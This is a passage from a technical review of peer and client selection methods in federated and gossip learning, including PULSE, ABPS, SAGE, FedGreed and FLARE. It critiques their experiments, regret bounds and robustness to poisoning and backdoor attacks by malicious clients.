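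It is less clear whether the remaining exchanges helped. On activity recognition with frequent contacts, PULSE reached 82% accuracy, compared with 68% for training alone and 61% for averaging with everyone. On fall and stress detection, it roughly matched training alone. But PULSE takes a training step on the device's own data at every encounter, even when it contacts nobody. The baseline that trained alone apparently took no such steps, since it scored 68% whether contacts were frequent or sparse. Some or all of the 14-point gain over training alone may therefore come from extra local training. A control that took the same steps but never contacted anyone would show whether the exchanges helped.

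### ABPS: partners that can refuse

*Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (Seidi, Roy and Das, 2026) lets hospitals choose partners by how much each partner improves their predictions. The task is to predict, from the first 24 hours of intensive care, whether a patient will die in hospital. The measure is AUROC, the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

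After merging models, a centre calculates each partner's contribution φ to its AUROC on held-out patients. With one partner, φ is the AUROC with the partner minus the AUROC without. With several, it is the Shapley value, which averages the partner's added benefit over all the subsets of partners it could join. The centre limits φ to between −0.1 and +0.1, then rescales it to between 0 and 1, so that no effect becomes 0.5. It adds the result to the first parameter of a Beta distribution and one minus the result to the second. For example, a partner that raises AUROC by 0.02 adds 0.6 to the first parameter and 0.4 to the second.

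Centres rank their peers by

mean of the Beta distribution + γ √(2 ln t / (n + 1))

with γ = √2, where UCB1 has 1. Each centre proposes to its peers in that order, and a peer accepts if its own index for the proposer is at least 0.5 and it has fewer than κ partners. In 10% of rounds, a random peer takes the top place. A centre that finds no partner rests for the round and exchanges nothing. Seidi and colleagues prove that resting is optimal when every peer's expected contribution is negative, which follows because Shapley values add up to the total change.

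Under the published settings, a centre cannot act on that result. The bonus is so large that even the worst record never makes a centre refuse a peer in a 50-round run. In round 50, after 49 trials, the bonus is still 0.56, so a peer with a mean of zero remains above the threshold of 0.5. The pseudocode also never compares the proposer's own estimate with the threshold, so a centre that expects harm from every peer still sends proposals.

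Yet 41% of centres rested in one experiment, where a filter let each centre consider only peers unlike itself. Seidi and colleagues attribute this to indexes below 0.5, but the indexes could not have been that low if γ was √2 there too. More likely, centres rested because each could have only one partner and many competed for the same few unusual peers. AUROC was 0.694 with the filter and 0.748 without it, so the experiment gives no evidence that resting protected any centre.

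#### The clinical results

The 230 "centres" are slices of one hospital's records, each holding the patients of one care unit in a two-year window. The database shifts every patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, so the windows mix real years almost at random. Slices of the same unit should therefore be nearly interchangeable. The main differences are between units. About 3% of patients die in the cardiovascular unit and 15% in the medical one.

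| Method | AUROC | Communication, plain averaging = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 0.587 | 0 |
| Plain averaging | 0.755 | 1.00 |
| FedDyn, the best federated baseline | 0.758 | 1.00 |
| ABPS, three partners | 0.753 | 1.50 |
| ABPS, one partner, compressed, local heads | 0.748 | 0.25 |
| ABPS-X, all extensions | 0.758 | 0.09 |
| Plain averaging with the same extensions | 0.691 | 0.31 |

ABPS-X matched the best baseline with 0.09 times the communication of plain averaging, but the bandit does not account for the savings. With three partners each, 230 centres form 345 pairs, 1.5 times the 230 links to a central server. With one partner each, they form 115 pairs, which lowers the ratio to 0.5, and sending numbers at half the precision lowers it to 0.25. ABPS-X reduces communication further by keeping more of each model local and stopping training early. Random pairing with the same extensions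 would send about as much per round.

Seidi and colleagues attribute ABPS-X's 6.7-point lead over plain averaging with the same extensions to Bayesian selection. But those extensions may suit averaging badly, since plain averaging with only local heads and compression reached 0.758. The experiments don't include ABPS-X with random partners, the control that would isolate the bandit's effect. On 40 larger slices, plain averaging reached 0.813 and ABPS-X peaked at 0.793, so the match in accuracy depends on having many small centres.

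#### What the regret bound assumes

For κ partners per round, the bound is

regret ≤ κ Σⱼ (8 ln T / Δⱼ + Δⱼ(1 + π²/3)) + ε T Δ̄

where Δⱼ is peer j's shortfall from the best peer, Δ̄ the average shortfall and ε the share of rounds with a random peer. Growth of order κ log T requires contributions that are independent and do not drift, and an ε that shrinks like 1/t. The experiments keep ε at 0.1, which makes the last term grow in proportion to T. The proof also says that refusals can only prevent choices of inferior peers. A refusal by the best peer, or by one that already has a partner, forces a worse choice, and if that happens in every round the regret also grows in proportion to T.

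The bound is far too loose for these runs in any case. With a shortfall of 0.1 per round over 50 rounds, one inferior peer adds more than 300 to the bound, while choosing that peer in every round would give a total shortfall of 5.

### SAGE: commit only with a certificate

In PULSE and ABPS, uncertainty about an unfamiliar peer raises its index, so the client is more likely to choose it. *SAGE* (Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) instead has a client commit to a peer only when the evidence shows that the peer beats a random neighbour. Otherwise the client picks a neighbour at random, which is random gossip, so it still exchanges with a peer even when it does not rank them.

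The client sends a few held-out inputs, called anchors, to all its neighbours. They return predictions and the client counts the errors against labels it keeps to itself. It starts with 16 anchors and can go on to 32, 64 and 128. After m anchors, each neighbour's measured error rate lies within

r = √(ln(2dL/δ) / (2m))

of its true rate, for all d neighbours and L stages at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The client commits if the best neighbour's error is more than 2r below the neighbourhood average. With six neighbours, four stages and δ = 0.1, the lead must exceed 88 percentage points after 16 anchors, 44 after 64 and 31 after 128.

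Those demands are high because sampling error shrinks only like 1/√m. To separate two peers whose error rates differ by Δ, a client needs an uncertainty smaller than Δ, so the number of anchors has to grow like 1/Δ². Xiao and colleagues show that certifying the single best peer takes at most about

(8/Δ²) ln(2dL/δ)

anchors. In the same example this is about 200 for a gap of 0.5, 1,200 for 0.2 and 4,900 for 0.1. They also prove that no rule can escape the 1/Δ² growth, although the constants are far apart. For two neighbours and a gap of 0.1, the lower bound is 12 anchors and the upper bound about 4,100. Clients in the experiments set aside a tenth of their data as anchors, around 100 examples on average, so most gaps were beyond their reach.

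The recommended version, SAGE-OS, also stops probing early. It applies a penalty of 0.002 to each prediction and stops when the penalty for the next batch would exceed the most that could be gained from knowing the best peer perfectly. With six neighbours, the penalty for the first 16 anchors is 0.19, so by this reckoning probing can't be worthwhile unless the best neighbour's error is at least 19 points below average. This threshold depends on the chosen penalty and would vanish if the penalty were zero.

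#### Selectors that always act

Xiao and colleagues simulated 50 clients for 250 rounds in each of 12 configurations, which combined two datasets (Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), two kinds of network and three degrees of non-IID data.

| Selector | Mean accuracy | Configurations better than random gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 32.1% | 0 of 12 |
| Random gossip | 37.8% | |
| Best of up to 128 anchors, always commits | 35.1% | 0 of 12 |
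| SAGE without the fallback, always commits | 35.3% | 0 of 12 |
| PENS | 36.3% | 1 of 12 |
| PFedDST | 37.3% | 4 of 12 |
| SAGE without early stopping | 37.6% | 5 of 12 |
| SAGE-OS | 37.5% | 7 of 12 |

The main finding is that selectors with no gossip fallback lost to gossip in every configuration, which is true of the two variants that Xiao and colleagues built themselves. The published selectors PENS and PFedDST also lack the fallback, and PFedDST beat gossip four times, though it sent about twice as many models. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences below a point mean little. The 2.3-point gap between SAGE with and without its fallback is more convincing because the version with the fallback did better in all 12 configurations.

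Xiao and colleagues suggest that the best-scoring neighbour can be a worse choice than a random one because low error on the anchors poorly predicts how the merged model will perform, and because many clients choose the same few peers. Two features of the design may add to the problem. The test favours neighbours with similar data, from whom a client has least to learn. It also scores a neighbour's whole model, including the classifier head, although the client receives only the encoder.

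SAGE without early stopping gossiped in 88% of decisions, so its similarity to gossip is expected. SAGE-OS used 24.5% of the anchor budget, yet its average accuracy was slightly lower than that of gossip, which needs no anchors. The clearest potential benefit is for the worst-off client, whose accuracy averaged 65.6% under SAGE without early stopping and 61.6% under gossip. Xiao and colleagues warn that this result is especially sensitive to the random seed.

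SAGE starts each round with no evidence, so a natural improvement would be to accumulate it across rounds, as a bandit does. *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?* (Xu and Leung, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation of 13 medical sites over 600 rounds. Each site could admit, reject or abstain on every part of every other site's model. A rule that needed proof from a single round's data never admitted anything. CS-Gate, which accumulates evidence across rounds, tested transfers against the site's current model and ended up admitting 55% of those that would help it and 2% of those that would harm it. When CS-Gate tested them against a frozen early copy instead, it admitted 29% of the harmful ones, because the site's model had changed since then.

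SAGE also has no option to skip an exchange. *PROSE* (Anagnostopoulos, 2026) adds that option, and the option to wait for a better peer, in a purely theoretical extension for moving devices. A peer's value is its compatibility multiplied by the chance that the link lasts through the transfer, minus the cost of the exchange. If exchange costs are equal, a peer with compatibility 0.8 and a 50% chance of keeping the link is therefore worth less than one with 0.5 and 90%. The device stops probing once the best immediate option, which may be doing nothing, is worth at least as much as continuing.

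### Own-data scores under attack

A score computed on the receiver's own data is harder to manipulate than one based on similarity to other clients. Under Pan and Tang's reward, three malicious neighbours that copy an honest model can make other honest models look abnormal, but they could not change those models' error rates on the receiver's anchors.

Xu and Leung's benchmark supports this for a simple attack, in which five of the 13 sites (38%) sent their updates reversed and doubled. Only two of the 14 methods, CS-Gate and FedFomo, left every group of honest sites better off, on average, than training alone. Both judge each source on the receiver's own data, and FedFomo does so by weighting peers by the receiver's validation loss. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum left every honest group worse off. But a reversed update does obvious damage on clean data, and Xu and Leung tested no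 backdoors.

Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, planted backdoors through 5% of the nodes, chosen for their positions in the network, and achieved high attack success without lowering accuracy on clean data. The anchors in SAGE and the held-out patient data in ABPS contain no triggers, so neither score would reveal the attack. Audits that probe a model with unusual inputs are meant to detect such backdoors.

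SAGE is also vulnerable because it scores a neighbour's predictions before receiving its model. A malicious neighbour can use a good model to predict on the anchors and then send a different one. The client would catch a crude switch by running the anchors through the received model before merging, but only if it received the whole model and not just the encoder.

ABPS scores a partner only after merging with it, so a malicious centre chosen as the only partner gets half the weight in the merged model on its first trial. Because of the cut-off at −0.1, a collapse in AUROC counts as no worse than a 0.1 drop, and the large bonus keeps the centre acceptable for the rest of a 50-round run.

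PULSE limits the damage better. A new peer has no influence at first, and peers can change only the head. If an attacker takes an honest gradient with an agreement of 0.5 and adds a backdoor component of equal length, at right angles to both that gradient and the receiver's own, agreement falls to 0.35. This is still positive, and the attacker's weight settles at about 6%. Each exchange then moves the head towards the backdoor by about 4% of the length of a local step. No one has tested whether repeated small changes like this would plant a working backdoor. Syros and colleagues' defence follows a similar principle, with a tighter size limit on peers' updates than on the client's own.

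### Random gossip is not a safe fallback

SAGE guarantees that, with high probability, the chosen peer's expected error is no higher than a random neighbour's. This offers little protection if many neighbours are malicious. At the 88% fallback rate, a client with 30% malicious neighbours would randomly draw a malicious one in about 26% of rounds and give its encoder half the weight.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024) simulated networks of 100 and 150 nodes that exchanged models at random while learning to read handwritten digits. 30% of the nodes trained on images that carried a trigger. When nodes exchanged models in many small pieces, honest nodes kept nearly normal accuracy on clean images but gave the attacker's answer for 10 to 20% of triggered ones, which was 10 to 20 times the rate without an attack. Larger pieces made the backdoor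 stronger. In a network with a few dominant hubs, placing the attackers at the best-connected nodes raised their success rate by a further 48 percentage points on average.

In a large open network, attackers can also bias the random draw by filling honest nodes' contact lists with malicious nodes' addresses. *AUPE* (2026) presents a sampling method that resists this when 26% of nodes are malicious, but even when it succeeds, attackers still appear in the lists in proportion to their numbers.

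SAGE can even fail to exclude attackers when the evidence clearly identifies them. Suppose four honest neighbours are wrong on 30% of the anchors and two malicious ones are wrong on all of them. The average error is 53%, so the best neighbour leads by 23 points, but SAGE requires a lead of 31 points even after 128 anchors. SAGE-OS stops after 64 and draws at random from all six neighbours, with a one in three chance of picking an attacker. Those 64 anchors are enough to separate the groups, since the honest neighbours' true error rates are at most 52% and the attackers' are at least 78%. A safer rule would exclude neighbours that are clearly worse than the client's own model, draw at random from the rest, and train alone if nobody remains.

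When the neighbours were honest, training alone lowered mean accuracy by 5.7 points relative to gossip in SAGE's experiments, and AUROC by 0.17 relative to plain averaging in the clinical experiments. A client should therefore need clear evidence against its neighbours before it chooses nobody, and accuracy on clean data cannot provide that evidence for a hidden backdoor.

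## FedGreed and FLARE: scoring clients without an exploration bonus

FedGreed and FLARE, two defences from 2025, score clients to decide whose updates to merge, and neither gives a bonus to clients it has rarely tried. FedGreed's server tests every client's model in every round, so it has no rarely tried clients to explore. FLARE's server receives updates from only 10 of 100 clients per round, so exploration could help.

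### FedGreed: adding models until the loss stops falling

*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) assumes the server has a trusted dataset. In each round, all N clients train and return their models, and the server then works as follows.

1. It computes each model's loss on the trusted data and sorts the models from lowest loss to highest.
2. It takes the best model as its starting point.
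3. It averages in the next model on the list, with equal weight for every model so far.
4. If the loss of the new average is lower, it goes back to step 3. Otherwise it stops and uses the previous average.

Sorting takes N loss evaluations and averaging at most N − 1 more, so ten clients need up to 19.

Suppose client C returns 2.1, B 2.0, D 2.5, A 1.8 and the malicious E −33.4, and the loss is the squared distance from 2.2. C ranks first with a loss of 0.01. Adding B gives an average of 2.05 and raises the loss to 0.0225, so the server stops and keeps only C. Adding D as well would have made the average exactly 2.2. Kritharakis and colleagues describe the method as choosing the best of all N averages, which would have selected 2.2, but their algorithm stops at the first average that doesn't reduce the loss.

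The aggregated model never does worse on the trusted data than the best single client model. If at least one client is honest, the aggregated model therefore does at least as well on those data as that client's model. A malicious client can rank first only if its model has a low loss on the trusted data, and Kritharakis and colleagues argue that such a model does little damage. This holds for damage that the trusted data can reveal, but those data contain no backdoor triggers, so they would not reveal a backdoor.

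The experiments used ten clients and 50 rounds. Three, five or eight clients attacked from round 10 onwards, either by flipping labels or adding random noise to their models. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the attacked rounds, first for FedGreed and then for Multi-Krum. High skew means each client's data come mostly from a few classes.

| Data and attack | 3 malicious | 5 malicious | 8 malicious |
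|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mild skew, label flipping | 63.2 / 49.7 | 61.6 / 22.7 | 52.5 / 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10, mild skew, noise | 63.4 / 63.4 | 61.6 / 11.0 | 32.8 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, high skew, label flipping | 77.8 / 59.8 | 72.4 / 43.8 | 52.3 / 11.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, high skew, noise | 19.4 / 79.8 | 11.7 / 71.9 | 11.3 / 10.0 |

With mild skew, FedGreed lost little accuracy when at most half the clients were malicious, and its accuracy on MNIST was still nearly 97% with eight attackers among the ten clients. But comparing it with Krum, the median and the trimmed mean at that level is uneven. Krum has no nearest neighbours left to score an update by when it assumes eight of ten clients are malicious, and the median and trimmed mean need an honest majority. FLTrust, which also uses trusted data, would have been a fairer comparison, but Kritharakis and colleagues did not test it.

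FedGreed failed badly with noise and highly skewed data (last row of the table). Its accuracy averaged below 20% in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and attacker count, although Kritharakis and colleagues call the failure rare. They attribute it to honest clients with skewed data, whose loss can be as high as an attacker's. For example, a model trained on two of ten classes may give each missing class a probability of 0.001. Its loss on balanced data is then at least 5.5, while a useless model that gives every class 10% has a loss of only 2.3. Averaging several skewed models normally corrects this, and without an attack FedGreed was about as accurate as plain averaging on highly skewed CIFAR-10 (50.5% and 50.3%, each averaged over three results). But FedGreed ranks the models individually before averaging any.

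### The price of trusted data

The server used half of each test set for scoring. On CIFAR-10, that is 5,000 images, roughly balanced across the classes and as many as the average client had for training. A server with that much clean data could train a model by itself, but the experiments don't show how good that model would be.

Other evidence also favours trusted data. *XFED* (2026) introduces an attack that did more damage than rival attacks against every defence tested except FLTrust, which uses a small trusted dataset. Label flipping and added noise are easier tests. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) found that about 40% of the defences it reviewed had been tested only against simplistic attacks, which can make a defence look more robust than it is.

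In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) object that collecting a representative sample of all clients' data on the server undermines the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. Their method, BANT, needs only a sample from the server's own data if the clients' data are similar enough. Its error bound includes a term that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of that sample.

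### Why full observation leaves nothing to explore

BANT also shows that a server can remember without exploring. It scores every participating client in every round and updates each client's weight by

new weight = (1 − β) × old weight + β × client's share of the total loss reduction

It excludes any update that would raise the loss in the current round, however good the client's record. Pan and Tang's trust rule does not automatically exclude such updates.

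Adding a UCB bonus would not help this kind of system. If the server has tested every client equally often, all the bonuses are the same and the ranking does not change. Under proportional sampling, an equal bonus does harm. In the earlier example with six neighbours, setting c to 0.5 raised the malicious neighbour's chance of being picked in a draw from 2.4% to 8.1%, with no benefit if the node tests everyone anyway. The worst design would count merges instead of tests, because it would give the largest bonuses to the clients the server had rejected most often.

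*Bandits with Side Observations* (Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet, 2018) sets out the theory. A learner that sees every option's reward can follow the leader, choosing the option with the best average so far, and its regret stays below a fixed limit however long it plays. With two clients whose mean scores differ by Δ, the chance that the worse one leads after t rounds is at most e^(−tΔ²/2). For a gap of 0.7, these bounds sum to 3.6 over all rounds, so the server makes fewer than four wrong choices on average after the first round. If the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose, following the leader can make it keep choosing the wrong option, and regret then grows in proportion to time. UCB reduces this to logarithmic growth. *From Bandits to Experts* (2011) studies settings between these two extremes.

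Degenne and colleagues also consider a learner that gets an extra observation in a share ε of rounds, without adding to its regret. However small ε is, regret can again stay below a fixed limit, of order log(1/ε)/Δ for each inferior option. An audit that does not lead to a merge is close to such an observation, though it takes computation. A node that audits separately from merging can therefore do much of its exploring without a bonus, for example by testing its neighbours in turn.

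### FLARE: three scores from ten clients

In FLARE, by Younesi and colleagues, the server scores each participating client in three ways.

- Consistency is the cosine similarity between the client's update and a running average of its own earlier updates.
- The anomaly score starts from the distance d between the update and the round's average, measured in standard deviations of each parameter. It is 1 up to d = 2.5 and e^(−0.5(d − 2.5)) beyond that.
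- The temporal score is 0.7 times the client's recent participation rate, plus 0.3/(1 + the variance of its response time).

Reputation is a weighted sum of the three. The weights shift towards the scores that currently best separate suspicious clients from trusted ones.

The published distance has a scaling problem. Its average square is about equal to the number of parameters, so for the 11.2-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network, a typical honest client has d ≈ 3,300 and an anomaly score of zero. Dividing the squared distance by the number of parameters would fix the scale, but with ten updates d could then never exceed 3, and the most extreme outlier would still score 0.78. The released code presumably does something else.

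The temporal score does the opposite of a UCB bonus, because it lowers the reputation of clients the server has rarely selected. When the server selects ten of 100 clients per round, an average client that always responds on time scores only 0.37.

The server gives a client's updates full weight while the client's reputation is at or above a threshold, which starts at 0.5, rises as the model converges and falls when the server sees many suspicious updates. Between half the threshold and the threshold, the updates count for less, which Younesi and colleagues call soft exclusion. Below half, the server leaves them out. Three flagged updates out of ten lower the threshold by 0.15, so an attacker could have some clients send obviously suspicious updates to protect another whose attack is subtler.

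### How a client regains its standing

FLARE raises a client's score by 0.05 after a good round and lowers it by 0.15 after a suspicious one, so a client needs three good rounds to make up for one suspicious round. If the client is selected once every ten rounds, that takes about 30 rounds. A new client starts at 0.5, so two suspicious rounds bring it down to 0.20, below the cut-off of 0.25.

A client whose reputation falls below the threshold may be unable to recover. In the experiments, the server draws at random only from clients that meet the threshold, so an excluded client gets no chance to show good behaviour. The pseudocode makes recovery even harder because it changes the reputations of all 100 clients in every round, including the 90 that sent nothing. A client below the threshold then keeps losing 0.15 per round without doing anything, while an untested client above it keeps gaining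 0.05.

Exploration is meant to help an honest client in this position, because a UCB bonus would eventually lead to another test. FLARE could run that test without merging the update, but the client would need to make one upload.

### Attacks that imitate honest updates

Two of the attacks in FLARE's experiments, A Little Is Enough and statistical mimicry, are designed to look statistically normal. Younesi and colleagues designed statistical mimicry, which blends the attacker's honest update with a sample from the estimated honest distribution, then adds a small push in the same direction every round. The table gives the full system's accuracy, in per cent, with 20% of clients malicious.

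| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 91.7 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
| Random noise | 90.6 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| Statistical mimicry | 82.6 | 71.5 | 51.1 |
| A Little Is Enough | 86.3 | 29.3 | 22.6 |

FLARE handles the crude attacks well. It reached 85.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with 30% of clients sending noise. It fails against the A Little Is Enough attack on the two harder datasets. More exploration would not help there, because the attackers' updates pass FLARE's tests.

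Younesi and colleagues also cite high F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as evidence that FLARE detects malicious clients, but these scores probably measure how well the model classifies images. They include 0.958 for MNIST without an attack, when there were no malicious clients to detect. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, the F1 scores have the same digits as the accuracies on all three datasets.

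Removing soft exclusion lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on average, more than removing any other component. Removing the temporal score lowered it by 2.8 points. Removing the privacy noise that clients add to their updates lowered it by 1.8 points, even though such noise normally makes a model worse, so differences of that size are hard to interpret. No ablation replaced reputation-based eligibility with random selection from all clients.

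### A learned trust policy

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* replaces hand-written rules with reinforcement learning. A small neural network takes as input each update's direction, size and effect on validation accuracy, along with the server's current assessment of the client. The server uses the network's output to raise, lower or maintain that client's trust. The method sometimes explores by picking one of these actions at random, but this tests ways of changing trust and does not seek out neglected clients.

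The tests used CIFAR-10 and ten clients, 20% of which planted a backdoor. Five clients took part in each round. After 50 rounds, the network reached 61.5% accuracy, while a linear version, a policy-gradient learner and a random policy all finished near 16%. The backdoor still worked 41% of the time, and the system's AUROC for telling malicious clients from honest ones was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

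The gap in accuracy may come mostly from the aggregation formula rather than from attackers. The server multiplies each client's model by its trust score, which is at most 1, and the published formula does not rescale the sum. If trust averages 0.9, aggregation alone shrinks the parameters by 10% per round. A policy that lowers trust at random would damage the model even if every client were honest. The comparison does not include plain averaging, which would be the obvious control.

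### What observation costs with 100 clients

Lakas and Ferrag (2026), in *VARS-FL*, combine server-side scoring with limited observation. Their clients are all honest and learn to detect attacks in network traffic. The server scores each selected client by how much its model reduces the loss on validation data, and computes

reputation = average of the last five scores × ln(1 + number of selections)

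After about 15 rounds of random selection, seven of the ten places go to the clients with the highest reputations and three to clients drawn at random from the rest. Accuracy averaged 81.9%, compared with 76.7% for random selection, but no run left out the three random places, so their effect on accuracy is unknown.

The opening rounds leave roughly 20 clients untested, and each client outside the top seven then waits 31 rounds on average for one of those three random places. A UCB rule would instead give the places to the least-tested clients, covering all 20 in seven rounds. The reputation formula also favours clients that have been selected often. A client with an average score of 0.6 over 20 selections has a reputation of 1.83, while a newcomer with one perfect score has 0.69. The newcomer needs five more perfect scores to overtake, which would take about 155 rounds, longer than the 100-round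 run.

The table compares the costs per round with 100 clients.

| Method | Models uploaded | Loss evaluations | Average rounds between tests of a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGreed, all clients | 100 | up to 199 | 1 |
| BANT, all clients | 100 | 101 | 1 |
| FedGreed, 10 random clients | 10 | up to 19 | 10 |
| VARS-FL | 10 | 11 | 31 outside the top seven |
| FLARE | 10 | none | about 10, or never if excluded |

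The size of the validation set matters as much as the number of evaluations. VARS-FL uses 110,407 validation examples, so its 11 evaluations take 1.2 million forward passes. FedGreed could score all 100 clients on 5,000 examples with 1.0 million forward passes.

Communication is often the tighter limit. At four bytes per parameter, 100 copies of FLARE's CIFAR-10 network come to about 4.5 gigabytes per round, compared with 6.4 megabytes for the small VARS-FL network. Testing every client also requires every client to train. In a decentralised network, the neighbours' models arrive anyway, so only computation limits the audits. Rounding probably removed that limit in some of Pan and Tang's runs.

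A bandit model with paid observations describes this trade-off more directly than UCB1 does. In *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024), the learner chooses an action and separately chooses which options to observe, with a penalty for each observation. An auditing node likewise decides separately whom to merge and whom to test. In the worst case, regret including these penalties grows like T^(2/3), faster than the √T of an ordinary adversarial bandit.

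Sampling clients to save communication weakens rules like Krum and the median, because a random sample can have a malicious majority (*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, 2026). FedGreed needs only one honest client in the sample. But if 80 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten, about one round in ten has no honest client. FedGreed would still merge at least one malicious client's model in such a round, unless the server had the option of keeping its current model.

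With very many clients, a bandit has too little data on each one. One setting in *XFED* has 50,000 clients, of which the server selects 500 per round, so UCB1 would need 100 rounds to try each client once. In FLARE, the server selects ten of 100 clients in each of 200 rounds, which allows about 20 tests per client on average. That is enough to make a client's record useful, but how the tests are divided among clients still matters.
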